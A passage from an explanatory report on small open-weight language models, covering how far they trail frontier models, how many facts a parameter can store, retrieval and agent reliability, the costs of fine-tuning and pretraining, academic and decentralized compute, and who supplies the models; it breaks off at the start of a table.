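If the frontier's horizon grows at a steady rate, a model that trails it by a certain number of months has a horizon shorter by this factor:

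factor = 2^(lag / doubling time)

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best model can handle tasks 2^(6 / 3.6), or about 3.2, times as long as a model six months behind can, and about 10 times as long as a model 12 months behind can. If the best public model can complete a 27-hour task half the time, a model six months behind would manage about 8.5 hours, roughly a working day, and a model 12 months behind would manage 2.7 hours.

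| Doubling time | Estimate by | 3 months behind | 6 months behind | 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Kinniment and colleagues | 1.8 times shorter | 3.2 | 10 |
| 4.3 months | METR | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| 5.5 months | Mozilla | 1.5 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 7 months | Kwa and colleagues | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |

The choice of doubling time matters more as the lag gets longer. Mozilla, for example, fitted METR's data with a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models and concluded that open models' lag of 4.4 months means closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long. With the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag gives a factor of 2.3. Mozilla also found that open models' horizons were doubling every 3.9 months, faster than its 5.5 months for closed models, which would mean they were catching up.

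The gap in capability can therefore grow even when the lag in months stays the same. When task horizons doubled every seven months, a model six months behind could handle tasks a little over half as long as the best model's. At the current, faster rate, it can handle tasks less than a third as long.

The conversion assumes the frontier grew steadily over the whole lag, although capability often jumps with a single release. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and horizons may grow at a different rate in other work. A 50% success rate is too low for many purposes, and models can reliably complete only shorter tasks.

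The most doubtful assumption is that a small model with the same test scores as an older closed model also has the same time horizon. This seems roughly true for the largest open models, since the 4.4-month lag Mozilla reports on task length is close to the four-month lag Epoch reports on general benchmarks. Small models may have strengths and weaknesses that don't show in an overall score. If they do worse on long tasks than their scores suggest, the real factor is larger.

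Small models can still become more useful while trailing the best models. A horizon of 2.7 hours would be about three times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which many programmers were paying to use in early 2025. METR has changed its tasks since then, so the comparison is loose, but it supports Raffel's version of the argument, that small models only have to be good enough. That argument doesn't hold for people who compete with users of the best models, because the factor of three or ten between the models matters most to them.

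## What small models lack: stored facts and reliability on long tasks

Qwen3.5 27B had the same overall score as GPT-5 at medium effort but did far worse on questions of fact. Distillation and longer training have made small models much better at reasoning, but have improved their knowledge less, because a model can't use reasoning to work out facts such as the year a particular museum opened, as it can the answer to a mathematics problem.

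### How many facts fit in a parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a model can hold. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject, an employer and a place of work. They drew these facts at random from fixed lists, so they knew exactly how much information the facts contained. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. Specifying one of 263 employers takes about 8 bits (log2(263)), and a whole biography takes about 50.

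The researchers turned the biographies into English sentences with many different wordings and trained models of various sizes on them from scratch. From each model's errors, they calculated the least information it must have stored. After enough training, the result was about 2 bits per parameter, whatever the model's size or shape. For a model with 27 billion parameters, that gives:

27 billion × 2 bits = 54 billion bits = 6.75 gigabytes

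Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, about a quarter of this capacity.

Real models fall well short of 2 bits per parameter, probably because their training is much less favourable. Models reached that figure only when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and with 100 appearances it fell to 1 bit. Mixing seven parts of junk text with one part of useful text cut a model's capacity for the useful facts twentyfold when each appeared 100 times. Labelling the useful text with its source, much as a web address would, reduced the loss to twofold.

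Compressing a model by rounding its parameters to 8 bits did not reduce its capacity to store facts, but rounding them to 4 bits, as many people do to run a model at home, cut that capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. The experiment tested only one rounding method, and the mixed formats now in use may lose less.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure from a different experiment. The researchers trained small models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so every token carried 11 bits and there was no pattern to learn. As they added strings, the amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

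| What the model stores | Bits per parameter | Capacity of 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 3.6 | 12.2 GB |
| Facts met 1,000 times | 2 | 6.75 GB |
| Facts met 100 times | 1 | 3.4 GB |
| Facts, after rounding to 4 bits | 0.7 | 2.4 GB |

The two estimates differ mainly because they count different things. A model trained on random strings can only memorise them, and Morris and colleagues counted every bit it memorised. The models trained on biographies also had to learn English and to connect a person with an employer however the sentence was worded, but Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts. Their figure is therefore the better guide to how many questions a model can answer. Both experiments used models far smaller than 27 billion parameters, so the capacities in the table are extrapolations.

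### The same limit in real models

Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested for this limit in models that people use. The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The hardest are about facts such as the founding years of little-known institutions and the research of rarely cited computer scientists. Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose about 16 points with each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, a hundredfold increase, roughly the difference between Qwen 3.8 27B and Kimi K3, would add about 32 points.

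For mixture-of-experts models, total size predicted the score better than the number of active parameters did. A fast model like Qwen4 35B A3B should therefore hold about as many facts as slower models with 35 billion parameters.

Li also compared models of similar size released between September 2023 and June 2026. Their factual scores rose by about 0.1 points a month, too little to distinguish from no improvement. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, scores at a given size rose by about 2 points a month. Letting a model reason before answering added only 2.3 points on average to its factual score. A better teacher model can't remove the limit either, since the student model still has to store each fact in its own parameters.

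The way Li chose the questions exaggerates the effect of size. Li sorted them by which of six increasingly large models could answer them, and dropped any that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. But this filter doesn't obviously explain why scores stayed flat over time. Scores on SimpleQA, another test of facts, also stayed flat, although Li had them for only ten models.

Models learn facts through repetition, so they mostly miss rare ones. For the best-known places and institutions in Li's test, models got 73% of names right but only 47% of founding years. Writers repeat a famous bridge's name far more often than they mention when it opened. A small model can therefore seem well informed in ordinary conversation but fail on a local regulation, an uncommon drug or a little-used programming library.

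### Lack of knowledge and willingness to guess

AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, also measures whether a model admits that it doesn't know. It had 6,000 questions on business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces one that asks in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". The instructions tell the model to admit it if it doesn't know. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one takes a point away, and declining to answer costs nothing:

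score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported scores of −42 for Qwen3.5 27B and −45 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. A Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters scored −30, and GPT-5 scored −10. A score of −42 means that Qwen3.5 27B got at least 42% of the questions wrong and at most 29% right.

These scores depend on both how much a model knows and how often it guesses. A model that knew nothing and always declined to answer would score zero, so a score far below zero means that the model guesses a lot. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page also lists a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right. MiniCPM5-1B, which has only a billion parameters, has the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it declines most of the questions. Developers can evidently train even a tiny model not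 to guess, although they can't make it store more facts than its size allows.

Large models also guess. At the test's launch, GPT-5 at high effort got 39% of the questions right, among the best results, but had a hallucination rate of 81%, according to *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 44, and Claude Fable 5.1, which got 67% of the questions right, had scored 43.

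Comparing two models from July 2026 separates the two effects. Inkling Small has 276 billion parameters, less than a third as many as Thinking Machines' full-size Inkling. In tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), it scored −9 against the larger model's 2. It guessed slightly less often but got only 31% of the questions right, against 40%. On GPQA Diamond, however, the smaller model led by 89% to 87%, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*. Both models are too large to run at home, but if removing two-thirds of the parameters lowers accuracy by nine points, a model with 27 billion will probably lose many more.

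### Looking facts up

The usual reply is that a small model doesn't need to remember facts if it can look them up. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. The collection can be on the user's own machine, so the user doesn't have to send searches to anyone else. English Wikipedia had 4.5 billion words in early 2024, or about 27 gigabytes of plain text at six bytes a word, so it would fit on most laptops.

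*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) tested models of 360 million to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, first without help and then, for most of the models, with a passage containing the answer. Given the passage, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model correctly answered 14.6% of the questions it had failed alone, or about 21% if near misses and wordy correct answers count.

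This result looks too pessimistic. Pandey found the passages by searching a 2% sample of Wikipedia for the text of each answer, and got a match for 756 of the 1,000 questions. If the answer is "Paris" or "1996", a passage can contain it and still be unrelated to the question. The models were also from 2024. The study didn't include a large model for comparison, so it can't show that size caused the failures.

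Small models have done much better when given text that clearly contained the information they needed. In the study of Finnish patient records, a model with 4 billion parameters answered 91.1% of the questions. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) found that with good retrieval, small models came close to larger ones at answering research questions with citations. The small models remained weaker at complex reasoning and in unfamiliar fields, and long or partly irrelevant passages worsened their answers more.

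Pandey's other main finding is that the 7-billion-parameter model lost 42% of its correct answers when it was given a passage with each question it had already answered correctly. Telling a 3-billion-parameter model to use the passages only if they helped made little difference. It scored 12.5% with them and 19.5% without. If many of the passages were irrelevant, these results show that the models couldn't ignore bad material.

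Retrieval also works only if the model searches when it lacks a fact, and it may produce a confident guess instead. It then needs the right search terms. If a tenant asks whether a landlord can keep a deposit, a good search would include the country and the name of the relevant law. A model that has never learned that name may find a page about another country's rules. The model must also select the most trustworthy result, which could mean choosing between a government page, a law firm's advertisement and an old forum post. These steps all require background knowledge, so retrieval reduces the need for stored facts but does not remove it.

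### How errors add up over a long task

An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a job. If it gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the job, its chance of completing n steps is:

chance of success = p^n

| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

These two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the first has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task and the second a 693-step task. A small difference in reliability can therefore produce a large difference in the length of task a model can complete.

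The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them, but neither is quite true. If an agent's mistakes are concentrated in a few hard jobs, it will finish more of the others than the formula predicts. If one wrong decision leads to more mistakes later, it will finish fewer jobs than predicted.

Correcting mistakes can matter even more. If the agent finds and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, a model that is 99% reliable per step behaves like one that is 99.9% reliable, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Programmers can often make this possible by having the agent run tests after each change. An agent that writes a market report has no such test, so a figure it invents early on may remain in the finished report.

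Small models have done well on some agent benchmarks. In April 2026, Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Agentic Index, compared with 46 for GPT-5 at medium effort. Gemma 4 31B completed 36% of a set of difficult command-line tasks, compared with 27% for GPT-5 at low effort. GPT-5 wasn't using its full reasoning effort, but these results suggest that small models can do at least some work as agents.

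Small models have done less well on longer tasks. The index that Artificial Analysis introduced in November gives 60% of its weight to agent work, including office projects in which a model can take up to 500 turns per task. Qwen 3.8 27B scores less than half as high on it as the best open model. This is consistent with the compounding formula, but the new tasks are also harder at each step and the score includes factual knowledge, so length alone can't explain the gap.

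With reasoning off, the same model scores 10 on these tasks, half its score at the highest reasoning setting, according to Artificial Analysis. At that setting, an average task takes 28.8 minutes on a hosted service that produces 64 tokens a second. It would take one to two hours at the 15 to 30 tokens a second that Willison measured at home. Someone who turns reasoning off to make a local model tolerably fast gives up much of its ability to do long tasks.

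### Languages other than English

Most claims about small models rest on scores from tests in English. Artificial Analysis tests other languages separately, with about 400 multiple-choice questions in each of 16 languages. Most of these are widely spoken, though the list includes Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese. Choosing among four options is much easier than writing a clear letter in Yoruba, so a model with a good score might still not be useful to someone who speaks little English.

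Small models may do worse in languages with little text online. A model with less capacity retains mainly what appears often in its training data, and both these languages and facts about their speakers appear there less often. In Li's test, views of a subject's English Wikipedia page were a much better predictor of whether models had learned about it than the number of languages with a page on it. This suggests that much of what models learn comes from English text.

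Finnish, with about five million speakers, is an encouraging exception. But Finland is a rich country with a lot of digital text, and the model was working from records it had been given. The results don't apply to a farmer asking a model on a phone about crop disease in a language with little online text. The claim that small models widen access is weakest for such users, who may also be the least able to pay for a larger model.

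### Small models for most steps and a large one for the rest

The strongest case for tolerating these weaknesses concerns agents. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* argues that most of an agent's requests use only a narrow part of a large model's abilities, such as reading a command, filling in a template or calling a software tool in an exact format. A small model trained on one format may follow it more reliably than a general model that has learned many. A 7-billion-parameter model also costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion parameters.

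The paper answers the objection that large models understand language better by arguing that a developer can fine-tune a small model for its task, let it reason for longer, and break the work into steps simple enough that broad understanding hardly matters. It recommends recording an agent's requests and the large model's responses, removing private data, and sorting the requests into recurring tasks. The developer then fine-tunes a small model for each task, usually on 10,000 to 100,000 examples, and repeats the process as new records come in.

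It also estimates how many requests small models could take over in three open-source agents. The last column below adds a rough calculation of the cost compared with using a large model for every request, assuming a small model costs a twentieth as much per request and all requests are equally long.

| Agent | Share for small models | Work left for a large model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, which imitates a software company | 60% | System design, planning, debugging | 43% |
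| Open Operator, which automates workflows | 40% | Multi-step reasoning, long conversations | 62% |
| Cradle, which operates programs through their screens | 70% | Changing screens, unexpected errors | 34% |

The shares are judgements based on what each agent does, and the paper doesn't report replacing the models and measuring the results. The savings would be smaller if the difficult requests were longer than the others, which seems likely.

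Failures could make the savings smaller than the table suggests. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and a small model that is 99% reliable takes over 60 of them from a large one that is 99.9% reliable. The chance of completing the job falls from 90% to 53%. If each attempt costs 43% as much, a completed job is still about a quarter cheaper, provided that someone notices the failures and they do no damage. If fine-tuning makes the small model 99.9% reliable on its own steps, the success rate doesn't fall. The argument therefore depends on how reliable specialised small models become at their tasks, which general benchmarks don't measure.

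Splitting a job between small and large models also requires a way to identify the hard steps. A small model can do this only if it can predict where it is likely to fail, and scores on AA-Omniscience suggest that many small models are bad at this. Using the large model instead means that it still has to manage the whole job. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey that also recommends small models by default, reserves large ones for complex reasoning, safety-critical judgement and combining information from long documents, which are often the tasks people most want help with.

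The arrangement makes sense for cutting a company's bills, but it does less for independence. An agent that sends 40% of its requests to a large model will stop working properly if the provider withdraws the model or raises its price beyond what the user can pay. Even the specialised small models are first trained on records of a large model's answers, and a closed provider's terms may forbid that use. Companies can collect such records quickly, but at 100 requests a job, one person would need 100 to 1,000 jobs to gather enough for a single task, and more if the requests varied. Using a large open-weight model for the hard steps would at least let the user switch between hosts, as long as some developer keeps releasing models that good.

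## What it costs to adapt a small model or train one from scratch

Someone who wants a specialised small model rarely has to train one from scratch, which costs around $10 million for a competitive model. There are several ways to adapt an existing model, and the cheapest is free.

| Method | What the builder needs | Hardware | Computing cost | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Clear instructions, perhaps a few examples | Whatever runs the model | Nothing extra | Describing the task well |
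| Low-rank fine-tuning | Hundreds or thousands of examples | One GPU | About $30 a day | Preparing examples, using ready-made tools |
| Full fine-tuning | The same, or more | Several datacentre GPUs | Tens to hundreds of dollars | Splitting a model across GPUs |
| Reinforcement learning | Problems with answers a program can check | Datacentre GPUs for thousands of hours | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars | Writing the checks, keeping training stable |
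| Training from scratch | Up to trillions of tokens of text | From one rented machine to a large cluster | $100 for a toy, about $10 million for a strong 27-billion-parameter model | A specialist team, for anything competitive |

These prices cover only computing. All the methods except the last require a good model that someone else has already trained and given away.

### Changing a model without retraining all of it

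Prompting changes the text a model receives but leaves its parameters unchanged. The user writes instructions and adds a few examples of good answers. Prompting works less well when a task needs more examples than fit comfortably in a prompt, or a style that is hard to describe.

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, which takes much more memory than running it. In a common set-up, each parameter needs 2 bytes for its value, 2 for the correction computed in training, and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages that steady the corrections. At 16 bytes each, 27 billion parameters need 432 gigabytes, which is more than fits on five 80-gigabyte datacentre GPUs.

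Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. A model's parameters are arranged in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + s × B × A

If W has d rows and d columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. The number r is the rank, and s is a fixed setting for the strength of the change. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix the same size as W but with a simpler structure. With a rank of 1, if B is the column (1, 2, 3) and A is the row (4, 0, 1), the product has the rows (4, 0, 1), (8, 0, 2) and (12, 0, 3). Every row is a multiple of A, so six numbers determine all nine. With a rank of 16, every row is a mixture of the 16 rows of A. LoRA relies on the assumption that a new task needs only a simple change like this.

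For a matrix of 5,120 by 5,120, the saving at rank 16 is:

full fine-tuning: 5,120 × 5,120 = 26,214,400 trained numbers

LoRA: (5,120 × 16) + (16 × 5,120) = 163,840 trained numbers

That is 160 times fewer. If a 27-billion-parameter model consisted entirely of matrices this size, LoRA would train about 169 million numbers. They would need 2.7 gigabytes of memory, on top of 54 gigabytes for the frozen model, so the job would fit on one 80-gigabyte GPU. With the frozen parameters compressed to 4 bits, it may fit on an RTX 5090, as long as the training examples are short.

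*LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports training 10,000 times fewer parameters for GPT-3 than full fine-tuning. Memory use fell only to a third, because the frozen parameters still have to be kept in memory. The results matched or beat full fine-tuning on all four models tested, though those models are now old. After training, the owner can add B × A to W, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. The owner can instead keep the additions in a separate file of about 340 megabytes and use one base model for many tasks.

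Renting a GPU to adapt a small model is cheap. Cruz's *Orion-100B* gives a mid-2026 price of $1.25 an hour, or $30 a day, for an 80 GB A100. For most people, collecting good examples is probably harder than paying for the GPU. Making a small change to each weight matrix works better for teaching a model a format or tone than for teaching it a large body of new facts.

### A reasoning model from 1,000 examples

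Full fine-tuning can also be cheap if the examples are few and well chosen. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to make an ordinary model reason at length. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's closed Gemini model write out its reasoning for each. They discarded badly formatted questions and those that either of two Qwen models could already solve, using Anthropic's Claude to mark the Qwen models' answers. They then chose 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subjects, favouring those with long solutions.

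Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs. That is about seven GPU-hours, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts at a few tens of dollars. The model solved 8 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 before this training and 15 afterward.

A trick applied while the model was running raised this to 17. Whenever the model tried to stop reasoning, the software removed the stop marker and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to check its work. The researchers presented this as a way to improve answers by using more computing. But Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that the apparent link between longer reasoning and better scores came largely from cutting the model off early, which lowers its score. Most of the gain on AIME came from the 1,000 examples.

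The choice of examples mattered. Models trained on 1,000 random examples, or on the 1,000 longest, solved only 10 or 11 of the AIME problems instead of 15, and training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain. Claude judged only 53.6% of the chosen solutions to be correct, so the student model seems to have learned the habit of working through a problem more than the answers.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* connects this to the hypothesis that a model acquires almost all its abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it how to present them. If so, s1 was cheap to train because Qwen2.5 had already learned the mathematics. A thousand examples didn't bring out all of that ability, though, since DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, trained on 800,000 samples, solved about 22 of the 30 problems.

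### Reinforcement learning for $7,800

Reinforcement learning costs more because the model generates many attempts at each problem. Alibaba used 17,920 GPU-hours on it for one 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which would cost about $36,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

Researchers at the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo did it for much less with an even smaller model, VibeThinker-1.5B, which they built by further training an existing model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that all the added training took 3,900 GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $7,800.

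The developers began by fine-tuning the model on worked solutions and saving copies along the way. For each branch of mathematics, they kept the copy most likely to find a correct answer in several tries, then averaged the parameters of the chosen copies. This was meant to give reinforcement learning a wide range of approaches to choose from. They then focused reinforcement learning on problems the model solved about half the time, since it learns little from problems it always or never solves.

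The model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 4.3% to 74.4%, against 70.0% for DeepSeek's original R1, which is over 400 times larger. Counted the same way, the corresponding training of R1 cost $294,000. Memorised questions are unlikely to explain the gain, even though the base model comes from the family that could recite old test problems. Alibaba released the base model in September 2024, before the 2025 competition, and the Weibo team removed training examples that shared ten words in a row with the tests. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, however, VibeThinker-1.5B scored 46.7%, against 71.5% for R1.

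In June 2026 the same company improved on this with *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which started from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for programming and learned from solutions written by unnamed "strong teacher models". The model scored 94.3% on AIME 2026, level with the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.2. It also passed 123 of 128 first attempts at problems from programming contests held that April and May, after its base model was finished. It probably cost much more than $7,800 to train, because it has twice as many parameters as the earlier model and learned from longer solutions.

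Its GPQA score was 70.2%, 12 points below DeepSeek V3.2's. The researchers conclude that a small model can learn to reason about problems with checkable answers, but that broad knowledge needs more parameters. This agrees with the experiments on how many facts a parameter can hold. Cheap training can therefore produce a small model that competes with much larger ones on specialized tasks, but not a good general assistant.

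### What the headline prices leave out

These prices cover only the final, successful run. For s1, they leave out the 58,000 Gemini solutions that the team didn't use, two Qwen models' attempts at more than 50,000 questions, and Claude's marking of those attempts. They also leave out the models trained on worse selections of examples, which the team needed to know that the final selection was good.

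Unreported experiments are common. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 229 lead authors. For 140 papers, it compared the number of GPUs reported in the paper with the number the lead author gave in the survey. The survey number was higher for 46% of these papers and lower for 15%. Some authors explained that they had run experiments they left out of the paper.

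Staff often cost more than computing. In the same survey, the median project had four contributors and lasted 123 days. Four people working full time at $50,000 a year each would earn about $67,000 in that time. Renting four A100s, the median number of GPUs in published papers, for every hour of those 123 days would cost about $15,000. Researchers usually work on several projects at once, but even at half time their pay would be more than double the GPU bill. VibeThinker-1.5B had ten authors, and its $7,800 cost excludes their salaries.

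The biggest omission is the base model.

### Training from scratch

As in the Chinchilla comparison, pretraining takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations. Two of the six are for computing the model's prediction, and the other four are for working out how to correct each parameter. For a model with 27 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, roughly the amount of text behind the current small models, this gives:

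6 × 27 billion × 30 trillion = 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations

An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, but large training runs typically manage about 40% of that. At 40%, the job takes 3.4 million GPU-hours, or nearly five months on 1,000 H100s. The cost depends on which GPUs the developer rents:

| GPU | Price per hour | GPU-hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | $2 (2025) | 3.4 million | $6.8 million |
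| B200 | $6.25 (mid-2026) | 1.5 million | $9.4 million |
| A100 | $1.25 (mid-2026) | 10.9 million | $13.6 million |

Hardware has become more expensive, so the mid-2026 prices are the better guide. A fair estimate for one successful training run is around $10 million.

Nearly all the computing behind s1 went into pretraining its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. By the same formula, that pretraining took about 2.4 million H100-hours if the model was trained on 18 trillion tokens, the most that Alibaba used for that family. This is about 350,000 times the seven H100-hours used to turn it into s1. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on as much text would take about 114,000 H100-hours and cost $230,000 at $2 an hour, nearly 30 times what VibeThinker-1.5B cost.

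Most of this expense comes from training on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. At the rule's 20 tokens per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model would need 540 billion tokens and about 61,000 H100-hours, or $120,000 at the same rate, but it would be much worse than the models people can already download for free. The longer training needed for a good small model makes replacing one about 55 times as expensive.

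Fully open models provide a check on these estimates. Ai2's OLMo 3 32B was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, which by the formula takes 810,000 H100-hours and costs $1.6 million at $2 an hour, before any fine-tuning or failed runs. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters and was trained on about 11 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 140,000 hours. Hugging Face reported that the main run took about 276,000 hours and that tests and debugging took another 161,000. The total would cost nearly $900,000 at $2 an hour, three times the formula's estimate. A newcomer planning to spend $10 million on a 27-billion-parameter model should therefore expect to need considerably more.

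Training a toy model costs very little. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, released in October 2025, contains all the code needed to train a small chatbot from scratch in about four hours on eight rented H100s, for roughly $100. The chatbot can hold a simple conversation but makes many mistakes, so anyone who wants a useful assistant would do much better to download one. The project is valuable because it lets a student work through every step of training, including pretraining.

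### What universities can afford

For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting any. The team also estimated how long various GPUs would take to train Pythia-1B, an open research model with a billion parameters, by timing a few training steps on each machine and calculating the time for the whole run. Four H100s, in a machine costing $130,000, would take eight days, while two RTX 3090 gaming cards, in a machine costing $4,000, would take 108 days.

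This was better than many academics had assumed. The model's original developers had used 64 GPUs for three days. With well-chosen software settings, four A100s could train it in 18 days. But training time rises steeply with model size. On the same four GPUs, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia would take 170 days, and a 27-billion-parameter model trained on 30 trillion tokens would take about 310 years.

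Access also varied widely among respondents. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four RTX 3090s in a desktop and no cluster. A Swiss researcher expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s, enough to finish the 27-billion-parameter example in about two weeks.

More recent figures show that academics have better GPUs but not many more of them. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language technology. Of the 2025 papers that stated how many GPUs they used, 36% used one or two and only 12% used nine or more. The GPUs used for the median paper had as much computing power as four A100s, 14 times the figure for 2020. Most of that increase came from newer chips.

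A lack of GPUs doesn't prevent influential research. From 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most computing power had at least 84% of the computing power across all papers but received only 27% to 32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation rank. These comparisons cover only papers that conferences accepted and whose authors reported their GPUs, so they leave out projects that researchers never started because they lacked the hardware.

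*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites figures showing that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that universities, on their own, produced none. The American government has tried to widen access with a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026 the government awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version.

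Public computing doesn't automatically reach the researchers with the fewest resources. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up 71% of the users of national computing resources and took about three-quarters of the computing time. Allen and Taufer point out that applying for grants and computing time requires staff and free time, which smaller universities often lack.

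In poorer countries, people may lack the money, equipment or skills even to fine-tune a model. In *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026), a university teacher says there is too little money for GPUs and most computers are too outdated for modern deep learning. A junior developer missed a deadline for an AI prototype because of a lack of practical experience with GPUs. Renting an A100 for a day would cost these people $30, but they would first have to learn how to use it.

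### Pooling computers over the internet

Many people own one good GPU, so some groups have tried to combine them to train models, but slow connections between the machines make this difficult. In ordinary training, every machine works on different text, and all of them exchange their corrections to the model after each step. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the corrections take up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives 60 megabits a second as a typical home upload speed. Sending the corrections once at that speed would take two hours, whereas a whole training step inside a datacentre often takes seconds.

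Covenant-72B, finished in March 2026, reduced this traffic in two ways. Each participant trained a full copy of the model for 30 steps before communicating, and then sent only the largest changes, compressed more than 146-fold (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Each exchange took 70 seconds and followed 20 minutes of training. Anyone could join, so a checking program tested whether each participant's changes improved the model's predictions, and the network paid the participants whose changes did.

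The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. It appears to be the largest model anyone has finished training this way. It scored 67.1% on the general knowledge test MMLU, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, but did worse than Llama on several common-sense tests. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes it as a model people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024. By the formula, training it took about a tenth of the computing that the 27-billion-parameter example needs.

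Anyone could join in principle, but participants were expected to have at least eight B200 GPUs. Cruz, whose company is developing a rival method, estimates that renting those costs about $50 an hour and says that "almost no one can join". At least 70 participants joined, and about 17 contributed to each round on average.

The alternative is to split the model so that each participant holds only a few of its layers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model this way on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, using 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs. The machines' owners came and went during training. For the same amount of computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a datacentre would have. At the network's pace, training the 27-billion-parameter example would take about 20 years.

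With this method, no participant ever has the whole model. The developers want to make it impossible for anyone to extract the weights, so that contributors can share any revenue from the model. People with ordinary graphics cards could then own part of a model they helped to build, but they couldn't download it and run it privately.

Claims of larger runs should be read with care. Cruz's Orion-100B has 100 billion parameters, but the team trained it on only 1.1 billion tokens, stopping after two days to save money. Their preparatory experiments used roughly 200 times as much computing as the run itself. 0G, a company with a competing system, cites a run with 107 billion parameters but presents the result as a training framework, whereas Covenant-72B is a model anyone can download.

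Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across computers on the internet, because they can attempt problems without constantly exchanging updates to the model. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way in its INTELLECT-2 project to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest completed training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the biggest models. The computation used in internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the leading labs, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough hardware to catch up this decade.

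A good small model is a more realistic target. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. A training network with that much usable computing power could train the 27-billion-parameter model in our example in about 23 days. But Folding@home's volunteers could work on separate pieces of the problem, and nobody has yet trained a model on a network nearly that large.

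## Who supplies the models and on what terms

Nobody has yet trained a leading small model on volunteers' computers, so people who run or adapt one rely on a developer that could afford to train it and chose to give it away. In December 2026, the best small models came from a few developers with very different businesses. The scores below are from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index.

| Developer | Main business | Best small model | Score |
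|---|---|---|---|
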